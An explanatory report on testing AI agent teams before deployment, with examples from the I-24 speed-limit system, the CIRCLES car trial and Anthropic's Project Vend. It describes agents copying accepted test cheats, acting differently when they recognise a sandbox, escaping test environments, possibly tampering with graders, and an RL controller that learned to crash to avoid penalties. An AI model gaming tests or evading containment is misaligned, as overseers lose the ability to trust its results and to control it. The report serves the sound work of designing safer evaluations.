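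Evidence is mixed on whether the habit carries over to other tasks. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Starting a new conversation for each task may therefore be a simple precaution.

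Something similar could happen in the office. Suppose the payroll program requires a contract number, the contract is not ready, and an agent enters eight zeros, which the program accepts. Other agents see the entry in a shared log and do the same, and soon the check no longer shows whether a contract exists. But Vaid's tasks were all programming problems, and in most experiments the first cheat came from a planted agent or record, so the percentages may not apply to payroll.

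The results also vary greatly by model. Most of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, which copied accepted cheats almost every time. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, 84 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3.5%. The ranking of models may also depend on the setting. Vaid cites work by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

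Group failures still occur with newer models, although some of these models do much better on particular tests. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) acknowledges a lot of uncertainty about how agents will interact at scale. A company should therefore test the models it will actually use, in a setup where they can see their teammates' graded work, instead of relying on a failure rate from a published study.

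### When agents recognise the test

An agent may notice that it is in a sandbox. Strong hints include an employee called Test User 7 with the bank account number 12345678, or a company where nobody ever sends an irrelevant message. Noticing this could change the agent's behavior even if it has no plan to deceive anyone. If it behaves more carefully than it would in real use, the test makes it look safer than it is. It could also assume that nothing is real, behave less carefully, and fail the test even though it would have acted safely in real use.

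Vaid's experiments show that information about a test can strongly change agents' behaviour. In one experiment, agents were told through a note in the shared record that the test was faulty. GPT-4.1 copied an accepted cheat in 44% of cases with the note and 86% without it, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 32% and 61%. The difference was much smaller for GPT-5.6 Luna, at 81% and 95%. Because the agents were told about the fault, these figures do not measure how often agents recognise a sandbox by themselves.

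The effect on the evidence could be large. Suppose a team recognises the test in a share q of its runs and never fails in those. Only the other runs then say anything about how it behaves at work, and after n runs without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from about 3/n to

3 / (n(1 − q))

With 3,000 team runs and q at 80%, the bound is 0.5% instead of 0.1%. Evaluators won't know q exactly, so they can't use this formula to correct a result, but it shows that another thousand runs in an obviously artificial sandbox may add little evidence.

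Testers can give the agents the same requests in tidy and more lifelike versions, and compare how often the agents break a rule in each. If the rates differ, the artificial setting is affecting the result. If they don't, the agents may still have recognised both versions as tests. Testers should also look for comments in the logs about being in a test and report those runs separately. A lack of such comments is weak evidence that the agents didn't recognise the test, because, as Reid and colleagues point out, an agent's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its action. The most useful comparison comes later, when the agents face live requests and testers can check whether the same kinds of mistake become more common.

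### When the sandbox does not hold

A sandbox is meant to make mistakes harmless, but it works only if the agents stay inside. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported that December. Developers therefore need separate evidence that a sandbox contains the agents, however well the agents do their tasks.

Singh and colleagues are also concerned that something could corrupt the test or its records. An agent that can change the grading program or the stored results can make the evidence worthless without leaving the sandbox. Testers should keep the grading program, the logs and the stop control on systems that the agents have no permission to change.

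For the onboarding team, the most important precaution is to keep anything valuable, such as real bank details, passwords for live systems and private employee data, out of the sandbox. If the boundary fails, the agents will have much less that they can use to do harm. This precaution does not protect outsiders, so the network should also block every connection that the test does not need.

### The checkpoint for touching live data

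In the next stage, the agents will read real hiring requests, but the system will not carry out the agents' decisions. This stage already needs a checkpoint because real documents contain private information and some come from strangers.

The whole team should first complete its planned number of runs in the configuration that will move to the next stage. Some runs should begin with a shared record that contains an accepted shortcut, a rejected one and a warning. Others should include a dishonest supplier and a document with misleading instructions. A single agent with all the team's tools should do the same tasks for comparison.

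Testers should then inject faults. Huo and colleagues list programs that respond too late, unreachable services and data whose format has changed. They cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7% to 8% of tests covered requirements such as security, speed and resilience, so developers have probably neglected this kind of testing. For each fault, the testers should record how far it spread and whether the agents noticed, asked for help or carried on. For example, it is better for the finance agent to question a wrong salary than for a person to find it at the end of the month.

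Someone who did not build the sandbox should check its isolation by confirming that live systems reject the sandbox credentials, that connections meant to be blocked fail, and that the external stop works while all the agents are busy. These checks need to be repeated after any change to the tools, permissions or network. For the next stage, the agents need new credentials that let them read the live data they require but not change it, send messages outside or make payments.

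Reviewers should check logs as well as outcomes, including the logs of a random sample of runs that appeared to succeed. Suppose the finance agent sets the right salary for Santos in two runs. In the first it reads the contract, and in the second it copies the salary of a colleague of Santos who happens to earn the same. The second run should count as a failure.

Agents can often do the same job in several acceptable ways, so testers have no single correct log to compare a run with. Huo and colleagues recommend metamorphic testing, which checks a relation that should hold between runs. For example, if testers swap the order in which two new employees arrive, neither person's salary should change. If either does, the agents are mixing up the employees' records, and the team of agents should go back to the sandbox before it handles a real employee's file.

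## From watching live data to controlling a highway

Shadow operation lets developers compare a system's decisions with those of whoever does the job now. For the office agents, a payroll clerk might enter Maria Santos's salary as usual while the finance agent records what it would have entered. If the two differ, someone checks the contract. Clerks make mistakes too, so a disagreement doesn't automatically count against the agent.

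This stage exposes the agents to messy live data and tests their timing. A highway controller that needs 40 seconds to choose speed limits is useless if the signs change every 30 seconds. Experts can also read the proposed decisions and say whether they would have accepted them.

It can't show how the world would respond. Suppose the existing controller posts 60 mph at a sign where a learned agent would have posted 40. In the notation of the Markov game, the traffic that follows comes from

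P(s′ | s, a_old)

while the developers need to know P(s′ | s, a_new). If the two controllers agree at every sign, these are the same and the log is good evidence. If they disagree, the log contains only the consequences of the old decision. Disagreements are the whole reason for replacing the old controller, so the evidence is weakest exactly where the new one is supposed to be better. Mistakes also can't build up, because an agent that proposes a bad limit never has to deal with the traffic that limit would have produced.

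### Training the highway agents

The developers of the Interstate 24 speed-limit system began with a simulator because supply-chain problems delayed the signs and sensors until June 2023. They had wanted to use data from the road instead, according to the Tennessee Department of Transportation's account of the project, *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (Castro and Barbour, 2025).

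In *MARVEL*, Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023) trained eight agents to control signs half a mile apart, upstream of a busy on-ramp on the simulated seven-mile road. Heavy traffic created a queue in the first hour, then the flow fell by half so the queue could clear. The researchers set only 5% of simulated drivers to obey the limits because they expected low compliance in Tennessee. One training run took about 12.5 hours on an ordinary desktop computer with a graphics card.

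Each agent observed the five numbers described earlier, chose one of the five limits from 30 to 70 mph, and received a reward with three weighted terms:

| Term | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | 0.2 | −10 if traffic moves at 35 mph or less and the sign shows anything but 30; otherwise 0 |
| Safety | 0.3 | Positive for a gradual slowdown; −2 for every 10 mph of difference if the limit is more than 10 mph above the next one downstream |
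| Mobility | 0.5 | (e^(v/70) − 1) / (e − 1), which rises from 0 to 1 as traffic speed v rises from 0 to 70 mph |

Suppose traffic is moving at 30 mph and the next sign downstream shows 30. An agent that posts 70 gets a reward of 0.2 × (−10) + 0.3 × (−8) + 0.5 × 0.31, or about −4.2. If it posts 30, it gets about 0.16.

The researchers then ran the policy with 34 agents on a simulated copy of the 17-mile westbound road, ten times in each of three scenarios with different traffic and with 5%, 50% or 100% of drivers complying. The learned policy (with the masking described below) shortened the longest queue by 14% to 59% compared with the rule-based controller in use on the real road. Variation in speed, their measure of safety, was about the same for both controllers and far lower than with no control. Queues were shortest with no control, so in the simulator the safety gain came with more delay.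 The simulation therefore predicted that, on the real road, the learned policy would produce shorter queues than the old controller with no loss of safety.

### From a proposed limit to a posted one

Despite the penalty, the trained agents broke the 10 mph step-down rule about twice per three-hour run in one scenario. The developers addressed this with invalid action masking, which removes forbidden options before the agent chooses. If the next sign downstream has chosen limit a, the agent cannot choose a limit above a + 10. With masking, the agents did not break the rule in any run.

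Safety guards work differently, because they change a choice after the agent has made it. Zhang and colleagues describe three:

- Speed matching keeps the sign close to the real traffic speed, which the traffic centre wanted so that limits would make sense to drivers. If an agent chooses 30, the guard replaces it with the traffic speed rounded up to the next multiple of 10, but never with more than 10 mph above the next sign downstream. If an agent chooses 70 in dense traffic, the guard also replaces it with the rounded speed.
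- The legal maximum lowers any limit that is too high for that stretch of road.
- Bounce correction changes a sign that shows a higher limit than both of its neighbours, since drivers would otherwise speed up for half a mile and then have to slow down again.

In a hypothetical row of six signs, drivers pass sign A first and sign F last, but the agents choose in the opposite order, starting with F.

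| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic speed | 24 | 48 | 52 | 27 | 38 | 68 |
| Agent's first choice | 30 | 50 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| After masking | 30 | 50 | **40** | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| After speed matching | 30 | 50 | 40 | 30 | **40** | 70 |
| After the legal maximum (65 at F) | 30 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 40 | **65** |
| After bounce correction | 30 | **40** | 40 | 30 | 40 | 65 |

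C would post 60, but D shows 30, so masking restricts C to 30 or 40. E selected 30, but traffic there is moving at 38, so speed matching raises E's limit to 40. B's limit of 50 is higher than the limits on both sides, so the last guard lowers it to 40.

The developers' papers give different formulas for that last step. The 2025 paper sets the middle sign to the higher of its two neighbours, as in the table, while a 2024 paper gives the lower. Lab-Work's *MARL-Based VSL Controllers*, the documentation for the released code, lists the corrections in the same order as the table but doesn't give the formula. In this example, the lower value would set B to 30. C would then show 40 between two signs at 30, which is a new bounce, and the program would already have passed C because it works upstream. The higher value is probably right, since it leaves the corrected sign at least as high as both its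 neighbours and so can never create a new bounce. Readers can check this by comparing every sign's limit before and after each correction on the morning of 22 April 2024, which the release includes.

A checkpoint reviewer should make that comparison, or read the running program, before relying on the guard.

### Ten weeks in shadow operation

From 1 January to 8 March 2024, the learned policy received live data from the road while the rule-based controller ran the signs. A revised version of *MARVEL* shows the policy's proposals for the westbound road on 8 January. Stop-and-go waves began at around 5:30 a.m., and the agents proposed gradual slowdowns ahead of several, although the simulator had produced no such waves. At around 9:10 a crash blocked the right shoulder. The agents had never trained on a crash, but their proposals looked reasonable to the researchers, who noted that this did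 not yet test how the speed limits would affect traffic.

The live road's sensors and data feed differed from the simulator's. In the simulator, each sign had one sensor within 0.2 miles. The real corridor had about 60 radar units that didn't line up with the signs, and there could be several between two signs, so the developers had to add a rule for choosing which one each agent would use. If all the units showed dense traffic, or all showed light traffic, the agent used the one with the lowest speed. Otherwise it used the one with the highest occupancy. The developers also had to fill in missing readings. The training simulator averaged traffic over 60 seconds, but the live feed averaged it over 90, so the agents detected new queues later than they had in training.

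Zhang and colleagues give no threshold for satisfactory behaviour in these tests. Someone outside the team can't tell how close the policy came to failing, or how often it disagreed with the controller running the signs.

The software has five separate environments. Three are at Vanderbilt University, for development, testing and mirroring the live system, and two are at the transportation department, for demonstration and live operation. A new version first runs for about a month at Vanderbilt on live data without controlling anything. It then connects to the traffic centre's software, where staff compare its responses with a checklist. It goes live only after it passes. By December 2024 the team had taken 16 releases through this procedure, some of which changed the algorithm and some only the software around it.

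The checklist tests whether the two programs work together, for example whether the system responds correctly to a message from the traffic centre. The test is necessary, but a policy that sent poor limits in the right format could pass it.

### All 67 signs on one day

Zhang and colleagues give a single start date for control, 8 March 2024, and describe no smaller group of signs that went first. The learned policy seems to have taken over all 67 at once. For a system that had only ever controlled simulated traffic, this looks like a large step, and it skipped the usual limit on scale in a pilot. (A separate trial on the same highway limited its scale to 100 cars.)

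Several things reduced the risk of letting the agents set speed limits on a live highway. Drivers had seen variable limits on these signs since June 2023, and software with fixed rules had helped set them since that September, so only the method of choosing the limits changed the following March. Drivers also still controlled their own cars, and the researchers had assumed that few would follow the limits closely. Staff at the traffic centre watched the corridor and could lower the maximum limit, for instance around roadworks. The centre's software, separate from the agents' software, checked every set of limits against the rules before posting it. The old controller also still worked, since the researchers ran it in shadow operation that June.

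The guards wouldn't catch every inappropriate speed. As printed, speed matching changes only choices of 30 and 70. If every agent chose 40 on a clear road with traffic at 70 mph, the speeds would obey the step-down rule, stay under the legal maximum and contain no bounce, so neither the masking nor the guards would change them. Ten weeks of logged proposals are good evidence that the policy doesn't do this in ordinary traffic, and that evidence is probably shadow operation's most valuable contribution here.

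Starting with one direction would have been an easy precaution. The agents on the westbound road don't observe those on the eastbound road, so each direction could have run alone. This would also have left 33 or 34 signs under the old controller for comparison, though the comparison would have been imperfect because the two directions have rush hours at different times of day.

### How often the guards stepped in

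Zhang and colleagues' headline result for the first six months is that the policy acted without correction up to 98% of the time. The full figures vary a lot more:

| Signs and hours | Policy unchanged | Speed matching | Legal maximum | Bounce correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All signs** | | | | |
| Westbound, all day | 81.3% | 1.8% | 16.1% | 0.8% |
| Westbound, peak hours | 78.4% | 7.3% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
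| Eastbound, all day | 87.4% | 2.6% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Eastbound, peak hours | 84.4% | 12.6% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| **Without the signs that have lower maximums** | | | | |
| Westbound, all day | 98.4% | 1.3% | 0 | 0.3% |
| Westbound, peak hours | 93.0% | 5.2% | 0 | 1.8% |
| Eastbound, all day | 97.6% | 2.1% | 0 | 0.3% |
| Eastbound, peak hours | 86.5% | 11.7% | 0 | 1.8% |

Across all the signs, the guards changed about 16% of the 34 million decisions. The 98% figure leaves out twelve signs and includes the quiet hours, when decisions are easy because nearly every sign can show 70. Even without those twelve signs, the guards changed more than one decision in eight at the eastbound peak. Training and the simulated tests both used the westbound road, which may partly explain this, though the paper doesn't test it. The figures also count masked decisions as the policy's own, so they don't measure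 how often an agent would have broken the step-down rule without masking.

The twelve signs, six in each direction, are on stretches where the legal maximum is below 70 mph. The shared policy wrongly assumes that every sign has the same five options. On a clear road, an agent at one of these signs chooses 70, and the guard lowers it to 55 or 65, every 30 seconds, for as long as traffic stays light. This is harmless to drivers at that sign, but the agent at the next sign upstream receives the uncorrected limit and acts as if the sign ahead showed 70. Because the legal maximum is applied after masking, a sign showing 70 could in principle be followed by one showing 55, a drop of 15 mph. Zhang and colleagues don't report that this happened, and the traffic centre's software should have caught it. Giving each agent its sign's legal maximum could have avoided the problem, but would have required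 retraining.

### Compared with the old controller

The clearest evidence about the learned policy comes from a comparison with the rule-based controller over 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. A four-mile stretch of the highway has seven westbound signs and 276 cameras that track individual vehicles. The researchers used the camera data to reconstruct the trips of virtual cars. If a car slowed to below 30 mph between two signs, the first sign should have shown 30 when the car passed it. A warning was false if a sign showed 30 but the car stayed above 40 mph until the next sign.

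| Controller | Data it used | Data for judging it | Slowdowns with a correct warning | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Radar | Radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Learned | Radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Rule-based | Radar | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned | Cameras, average of all lanes | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |
| Learned | Cameras, each lane separately | Cameras | 96.1% | 1.6% |

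The learned policy missed 11.4% of slowdowns, compared with 25.6% for the old controller, and the two had practically the same rate of false warnings. Both controllers received the same radar data at the same time, so neither weather nor traffic growth can explain the improvement.

The first two rows show that a policy's measured success depends on the data used to check it. Checked against radar data, the policy seemed to catch 98% of slowdowns, but the cameras detected many that averaging had removed from the radar readings. A developer without cameras would not have known these were missing. Better input would also help more than a better policy might, since camera data alone raised the result from 88.6% to 94.0%.

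In this comparison the old controller was the one in shadow operation, so it was responding to traffic that the learned policy had shaped by running the signs. This probably matters little if few drivers comply, but nobody has measured the effect. The test also slightly favours the learned policy by design, because the policy's reward included a heavy penalty for failing to show 30 in slow traffic, which is nearly the same as a missed warning.

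Zhang and colleagues also measured how quickly each controller responded to unexpected congestion, such as the queue behind a crash. They marked 546 such events by hand between January and June 2024. The old controller took 2.15 minutes on average to respond. The learned policy was 75% faster, responding in a little over half a minute. Events appeared in the traffic centre's records only after more than nine minutes, though staff may have known about them earlier. The learned policy was still in shadow operation for the first ten weeks of this period, but that matters less here than elsewhere, because the start of a queue behind a crash doesn't depend much on which controller is setting the limits.

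The two results show that drivers got more warnings and got them sooner, but they don't measure crashes. The researchers had listed drivers' response to the limits as a question for later work, and the simulator's prediction of shorter queues also needs a separate test.

### Crashes before and after

The most widely repeated results are that the system reduced crashes by 26% and secondary crashes, which happen in the aftermath of an earlier one, by 50%. These figures come from comparing the year before the signs went live on 20 June 2023 with the year after. The researchers called the signs "active" when the one nearest to a crash showed a speed limit below its maximum. For the year before, they ran old radar data through the algorithm to work out whether the nearest sign would have been active.

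| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Signs inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Both together | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The 26% figure is not in these data and seems to be the sum of the 14% fall and the 12% rise. The reasoning is sensible, because crashes might have risen by 12% everywhere without the signs. But that rise would give an expected 20.7 crashes a month with active signs, and the observed 15.8 is 24% lower. The total number of crashes hardly changed, while traffic grew by 6.6%.

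The pattern may also have another explanation. Crashes fell by 2.6 a month in the first row and rose by 2.9 in the second. If the real signs were active slightly less often than the reconstruction assumed for the year before, some crashes would move from the first row to the second without any change in safety. However, Castro and Barbour report that crashes rose by about 19% on Interstate 65 south of Nashville and 9% on Interstate 40 to the east, so a rise on Interstate 24 would not have been surprising. They also report that the traffic centre now records a larger share of crashes than it used to, which would make the year after look worse than it was.

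Chance may also have contributed to the 14% drop in crashes, from about 221 to 190. If crashes occur independently, a drop of that size is within the normal variation between two years. The fall in secondary crashes, from about 86 to 43, is too large for normal variation to explain.

None of this is strong evidence about the learned policy, which controlled the signs for only the last 104 days of the year after, or 28% of the time. Overhead signs that close individual lanes also came into use on the same day as the speed limits, so the crash figures are evidence about all the new equipment, mostly under the old controller. Zhang and colleagues state that they combined data from the two controllers to get a larger sample, but their abstract puts the crash results directly after the comparison with the old controller, where a reader could easily credit them to the agents.

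### Evaluations since 2025

CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, a notice about the Vanderbilt project, reports that the system made 70 million decisions in its first year, with 98% still made without intervention.

Castro and Barbour compared crashes over a longer period, from January 2021 to the end of 2024, using the state's crash database, which contains far more crashes. After the signs went live, primary crashes fell by 7% and rear-end collisions by 10%. The US Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) reports that annual primary crashes fell from 1,811 to 1,679 and rear-end collisions from 770 to 697. The monthly figures above add up to about 500 crashes a year because they include only crashes that caused unusual congestion and appeared in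 the traffic centre's records. In its headline, the department credits the decision system with the 14% reduction, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

A separate evaluation of the same corridor, the US Department of Transportation's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee’s I-24 Smart Corridor Reduced Overall* (2026), reports that crashes fell by 18.1% after the speed-limit and lane signs were introduced. Secondary crashes fell by only 13.8%, compared with 50% in the earlier analysis. The average westbound trip grew from 26 to 32.5 minutes over two years, whereas Castro and Barbour had found almost no change in travel times. Westbound traffic also increased by about 10%, so the signs may not have caused the longer trips. The estimated return was $4.98 per dollar in one evaluation and $1.13 in the other, though the two cover different equipment and value future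 benefits differently.

The US Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026) found 22% fewer fatal and injury crashes and 9% fewer rear-end crashes with variable limits in Virginia. Improvements of this size are therefore plausible on Interstate 24, but they could come from variable limits themselves, regardless of how the limits are set.

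The transportation department could separate the policy's effect from that of the signs by alternating between the two controllers, perhaps week by week. Castro and Barbour explain that the department refused to switch the system off for a comparison because that would deprive the public of its benefits. Alternating would avoid this objection because one controller would always be running. But crashes are rare, at about 18 a month with active signs, so the comparison would need nearly seven years to have an 80% chance of detecting a 14% difference between the controllers. Missed warnings are much more common, and 15 mornings were enough to show a clear difference in them.

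## Limited pilots in the real world

The highway agents took over all 67 signs at once, but most teams of agents can start with a smaller pilot. Developers can then loosen the pilot's limits, preferably one at a time, as evidence comes in.

### What a pilot can limit

The onboarding company wanted to run its agents for three months at one office, with up to 200 new employees. That plan already limits place, time and scale, and the company can add other limits:

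| Limit | In the onboarding pilot | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Place | One office | The payroll program may also serve other offices |
| Time | Three months | Year-end tax work never comes up |
| Number of agents | One each for HR, IT and finance | Several copies might edit the same record |
| Spending | $20,000 a day for the whole team | Many small wrong payments fit under the cap |
| Permissions | The finance agent cannot add employees | Two agents may still combine their permissions |
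| Reversibility | Payments wait overnight before they leave | The delay is useless if nobody checks the queue |

A rough formula shows why the spending limit matters. If a is the largest payment an agent can make, r the number of payments per hour and t the hours until someone notices a fault, the most the company can lose is

L = a · r · t

If the agents can make 20 payments an hour of up to $5,000 each, and a fault goes unnoticed for an eight-hour day, the possible loss L is $800,000. The daily cap reduces it to $20,000. The cap should apply to all the agents combined, and the payroll program should enforce it. Telling the agents to stay under the cap is a weaker safeguard, as the stock agent's $9,999 orders showed.

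### From advice to independent action

Developers can also limit how much the agents do without a person. At the lowest level of authority, the finance agent proposes a monthly salary of $3,000 for Maria Santos, and a payroll clerk enters the figure. At the next level, the agent prepares the entry and the clerk approves it. At the highest level, the agent makes the entry itself and the clerk reviews it later, perhaps as part of a sample.

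It makes sense to set the level of oversight for each kind of action instead of each agent. A wrongly opened email account is easy to close, so the IT agent could soon open accounts and have them reviewed afterward, while payments to a new bank account might need approval in advance for years. Combinations of actions need separate attention. Adding an employee and making a first payment may each look routine on their own, so the approver should see both steps together, along with the contract.

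Each level also produces different evidence. The advice level shows how often people accept the agents' proposals, and the approval level shows how often people correct them. At both levels, a person reviews one agent's work before another agent uses it, so only the highest level shows how agents handle one another's uncorrected mistakes.

Some systems have to act too quickly to wait for approval. In heavy traffic, for example, a driver supervises a self-driving car and can take over.

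### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, sixteen months before the learned policy took over the speed-limit signs, the CIRCLES Consortium of universities and partners tested 100 partly automated cars on the same highway. The cars were meant to smooth out stop-and-go waves, which form when drivers in dense traffic brake a little harder than the car in front. The automation controlled only speed and following distance, while a person steered.

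The idea came from a small test on a circular track, which *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes. One automated car drove among about 20 others. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), a stop-and-go wave appeared while people drove all the cars and became stable after about 90 seconds. The automated car smoothed the wave, which returned when the car's driver took back control at the end. This sequence is good evidence that the automation caused the smoothing.

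The next test, in August 2021, took place in live traffic with 11 cars, four of them automated. *Medium-scale to large-scale implementation of cyber-physical human experiments in live traffic* (McQuade, Denaro and colleagues, 2022) reports that the four automated cars' drivers were doctoral students who had helped design the controllers. Every car also had a second person with a radio, and police stopped traffic so the group could enter the highway together. In one drive, the drivers of two automated cars each switched the controller off a few times.

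Most of these arrangements would not work with 100 cars. Ameli, McQuade and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* that if all the cars turned round at the same exit, they would add about 176 cars an hour to a traffic light where 355 normally turned left. The team therefore split the cars between two overlapping loops. It also trained 170 drivers for the 100 cars so that they could take breaks and stay alert. It told them to put safety first, then following the route, then switching on the controller, then staying in the assigned lane. Staff at a headquarters monitored every car's equipment live.

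*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the controller's training. In simulation, one automated car followed a recorded trip from the real highway, with 24 simulated human drivers behind it. The first version learned to crash to avoid penalties. The simulated crashes stopped in a later version with a longer time horizon and a reward based on the fuel use of all 25 cars. The final version set a maximum speed and one of three following distances on the car's ordinary cruise control, rather than pressing the pedals itself.

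During the week of the trial, a small group of cars usually tried out changes before the main fleet received them:

| Day | Main fleet | Small group | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Over 80 cars with ordinary cruise control | 5 with the learned controller | Slow response; missing speed targets; cruise speed of 59 mph set in stopped cars |
| Tuesday | None, because of bad weather | 8 | None listed |
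| Wednesday | Over 80 with the learned controller | 10 | Some eastbound cars identified as westbound; server offline for about 10 minutes |
| Thursday | Over 80 with the learned controller | 10 | Server slow or unresponsive |
| Friday | 100 with the learned controller | None | None listed |

The cruise-speed fault is a good example of the kind of problem a small group is meant to reveal. After Monday, the team changed the limits on the controller's output. A stationary car can now receive a setting of at most 20 mph, according to the formula that Jang and colleagues give.

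Thursday's fault came from a server that every car depended on. Its most demanding query had grown until the server could no longer keep up. The team fixed this by running the query periodically and storing the answer, which made it over 100 times faster. Ameli and colleagues report that the equipment in every car worked in all four full runs, so checking individual cars would not have revealed the problem.

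The trial is weaker evidence about learned cooperation than its size suggests. Each controller trained alone, with no other automated car in the simulation, and the controllers did not communicate directly with each other on the road. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* explains that a central planner linked them indirectly by collecting data from outside providers and the cars themselves, then sending each car a target speed. The trial therefore tested whether many copies of a controller could run together safely on shared equipment, not whether agents that had learned to work as a team would still do so in real traffic.

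### Simulated, estimated and measured savings

The U.S. Department of Energy, which funded the project, had set a target in advance of at least 10% energy savings. Several published figures seem to meet it, but they describe different things:

| Saving | Kind | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Over 15% | Simulated | An earlier type of controller, on trips with many waves |
| 8% and 23% | Simulated | The low-speed half of the final controller, in two kinds of congestion |
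| 9% | Simulated | The complete final controller, on one congested trip |
| 15–20% | Estimated | Traffic around the controlled cars in the field |

Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) reported the first figure in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assuming that 4% of cars were automated. The second and third figures are increases in miles per gallon from Jang and colleagues. They needed two controllers because the one that worked best in congestion slowed free-flowing traffic by 27.5%. The second controller took over above 60 mph. The last figure is from *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a post by the Berkeley researchers.

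The fuel figures for the surrounding cars in the published field analysis are estimates rather than meter readings. The highway's cameras tracked each car, and a model calculated fuel use from the car's type, speed and acceleration and the slope of the road. This is a sensible method, since nobody could put a fuel meter in every commuter's car.

Nobody knows how the traffic would have moved without the controlled cars. Tuesday was the natural day for comparison, but the weather was bad and eight cars were scheduled to run the learned controller. Jang and colleagues therefore compared cars at different distances behind a controlled car. Those close behind varied less in speed and used less fuel. On Friday, a combined measure of the spread in speed and acceleration in slow traffic was 29% lower within 300 metres behind a controlled car than 300 to 600 metres behind.

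Smoother driving is the best-supported result, because the cameras measured it directly. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) also reported smoother driving behind a single car with a hand-designed controller. The fuel comparison is less convincing because it used fuel per unit of time, and cars close behind a controlled car also drove more slowly. A car that burns 10% less fuel per second while driving 10% slower uses the same amount per mile. Drivers also switched the controller on only when they judged it safe, so the traffic around an active controller may already have been calmer.

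The consortium could have repeated the off-on-off sequence from the circular track by switching off all the controllers for randomly chosen periods each morning. The full trial ran for only three mornings, so the result would still have been rough, but it would have compared the same road with and without the controllers in similar weather.

### A shop run by agents

Project Vend, by Anthropic and the safety company Andon Labs, is one of the few pilots of language-model agents that can be compared with a simulation. Andon Labs had already built Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for months, ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a daily fee. In the first results, from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned $500 into about $2,200 on average, more than twice what a person managed in one attempt. But every model had some runs that failed, for example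 because the agent misread a delivery date and never recovered. The simulation therefore predicted that an agent would usually make a profit but occasionally fail.

Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop, with a fridge and a self-checkout, in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, The Decoder reports. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers. Anthropic explains that the customers were real people, its own employees, but the supply side was simulated. The email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without the agent's knowledge. Some limits were only instructions in the prompt. Willison quotes it in *Project Vend*, including the number of items that would fit and a request not to order far more than that.

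Claudius, the AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's Project Vend, lost money. Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures* lists the agent's errors: wrong prices, an invented payment account and tungsten cubes sold at a loss. On 1 April the agent insisted that it could deliver goods in person while wearing a blazer.

Vending-Bench had revealed some strange behaviour in advance, but its simulated customers were essentially a formula that responded to factors such as price and the day of the week, so they could not ask for discounts. Real customers asked repeatedly once they saw that it worked. In a later phase, staff tried to buy gold bars below the market price. When the machine moved to the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal, reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).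 The move had exposed the agent to a new kind of customer, who caused a failure that its earlier customers had not produced on that scale.

In the second phase, Anthropic added two agents to the original one, Claudius. Seymour Cash acted as chief executive, and Clothius handled merchandise. Anthropic also gave Claudius better tools, including a customer database. The Decoder reports that the shop became profitable and that weeks with negative margins largely ended.

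It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the new chief executive, Seymour Cash, which set goals and approved plans, because the models and tools changed in the same phase and the business expanded to New York and London. *Project Vend*, a Russian-language summary of Anthropic's report, attributes more of the improvement to fixed procedures and price checks than to pressure on the agent. Seymour Cash also approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, as one would expect if it shared the shopkeeper's eagerness to please. A single agent with the new tools and procedures would have been a useful comparison.

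The added agent also created a new way to fail. When staff helped choose a name for the chief executive, Claudius mistook this for an election to the position and nearly replaced Seymour Cash with an employee. The experiment's supervisors stepped in.

The 2026 follow-ups expanded the agents' authority more than their number. In April, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco where an AI manager, Luna, supervised human staff. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of a policy it had written and forgotten. An agent that forgets its own rules can treat two employees differently for the same conduct, and a dismissal is much harder to undo than a pricing mistake.

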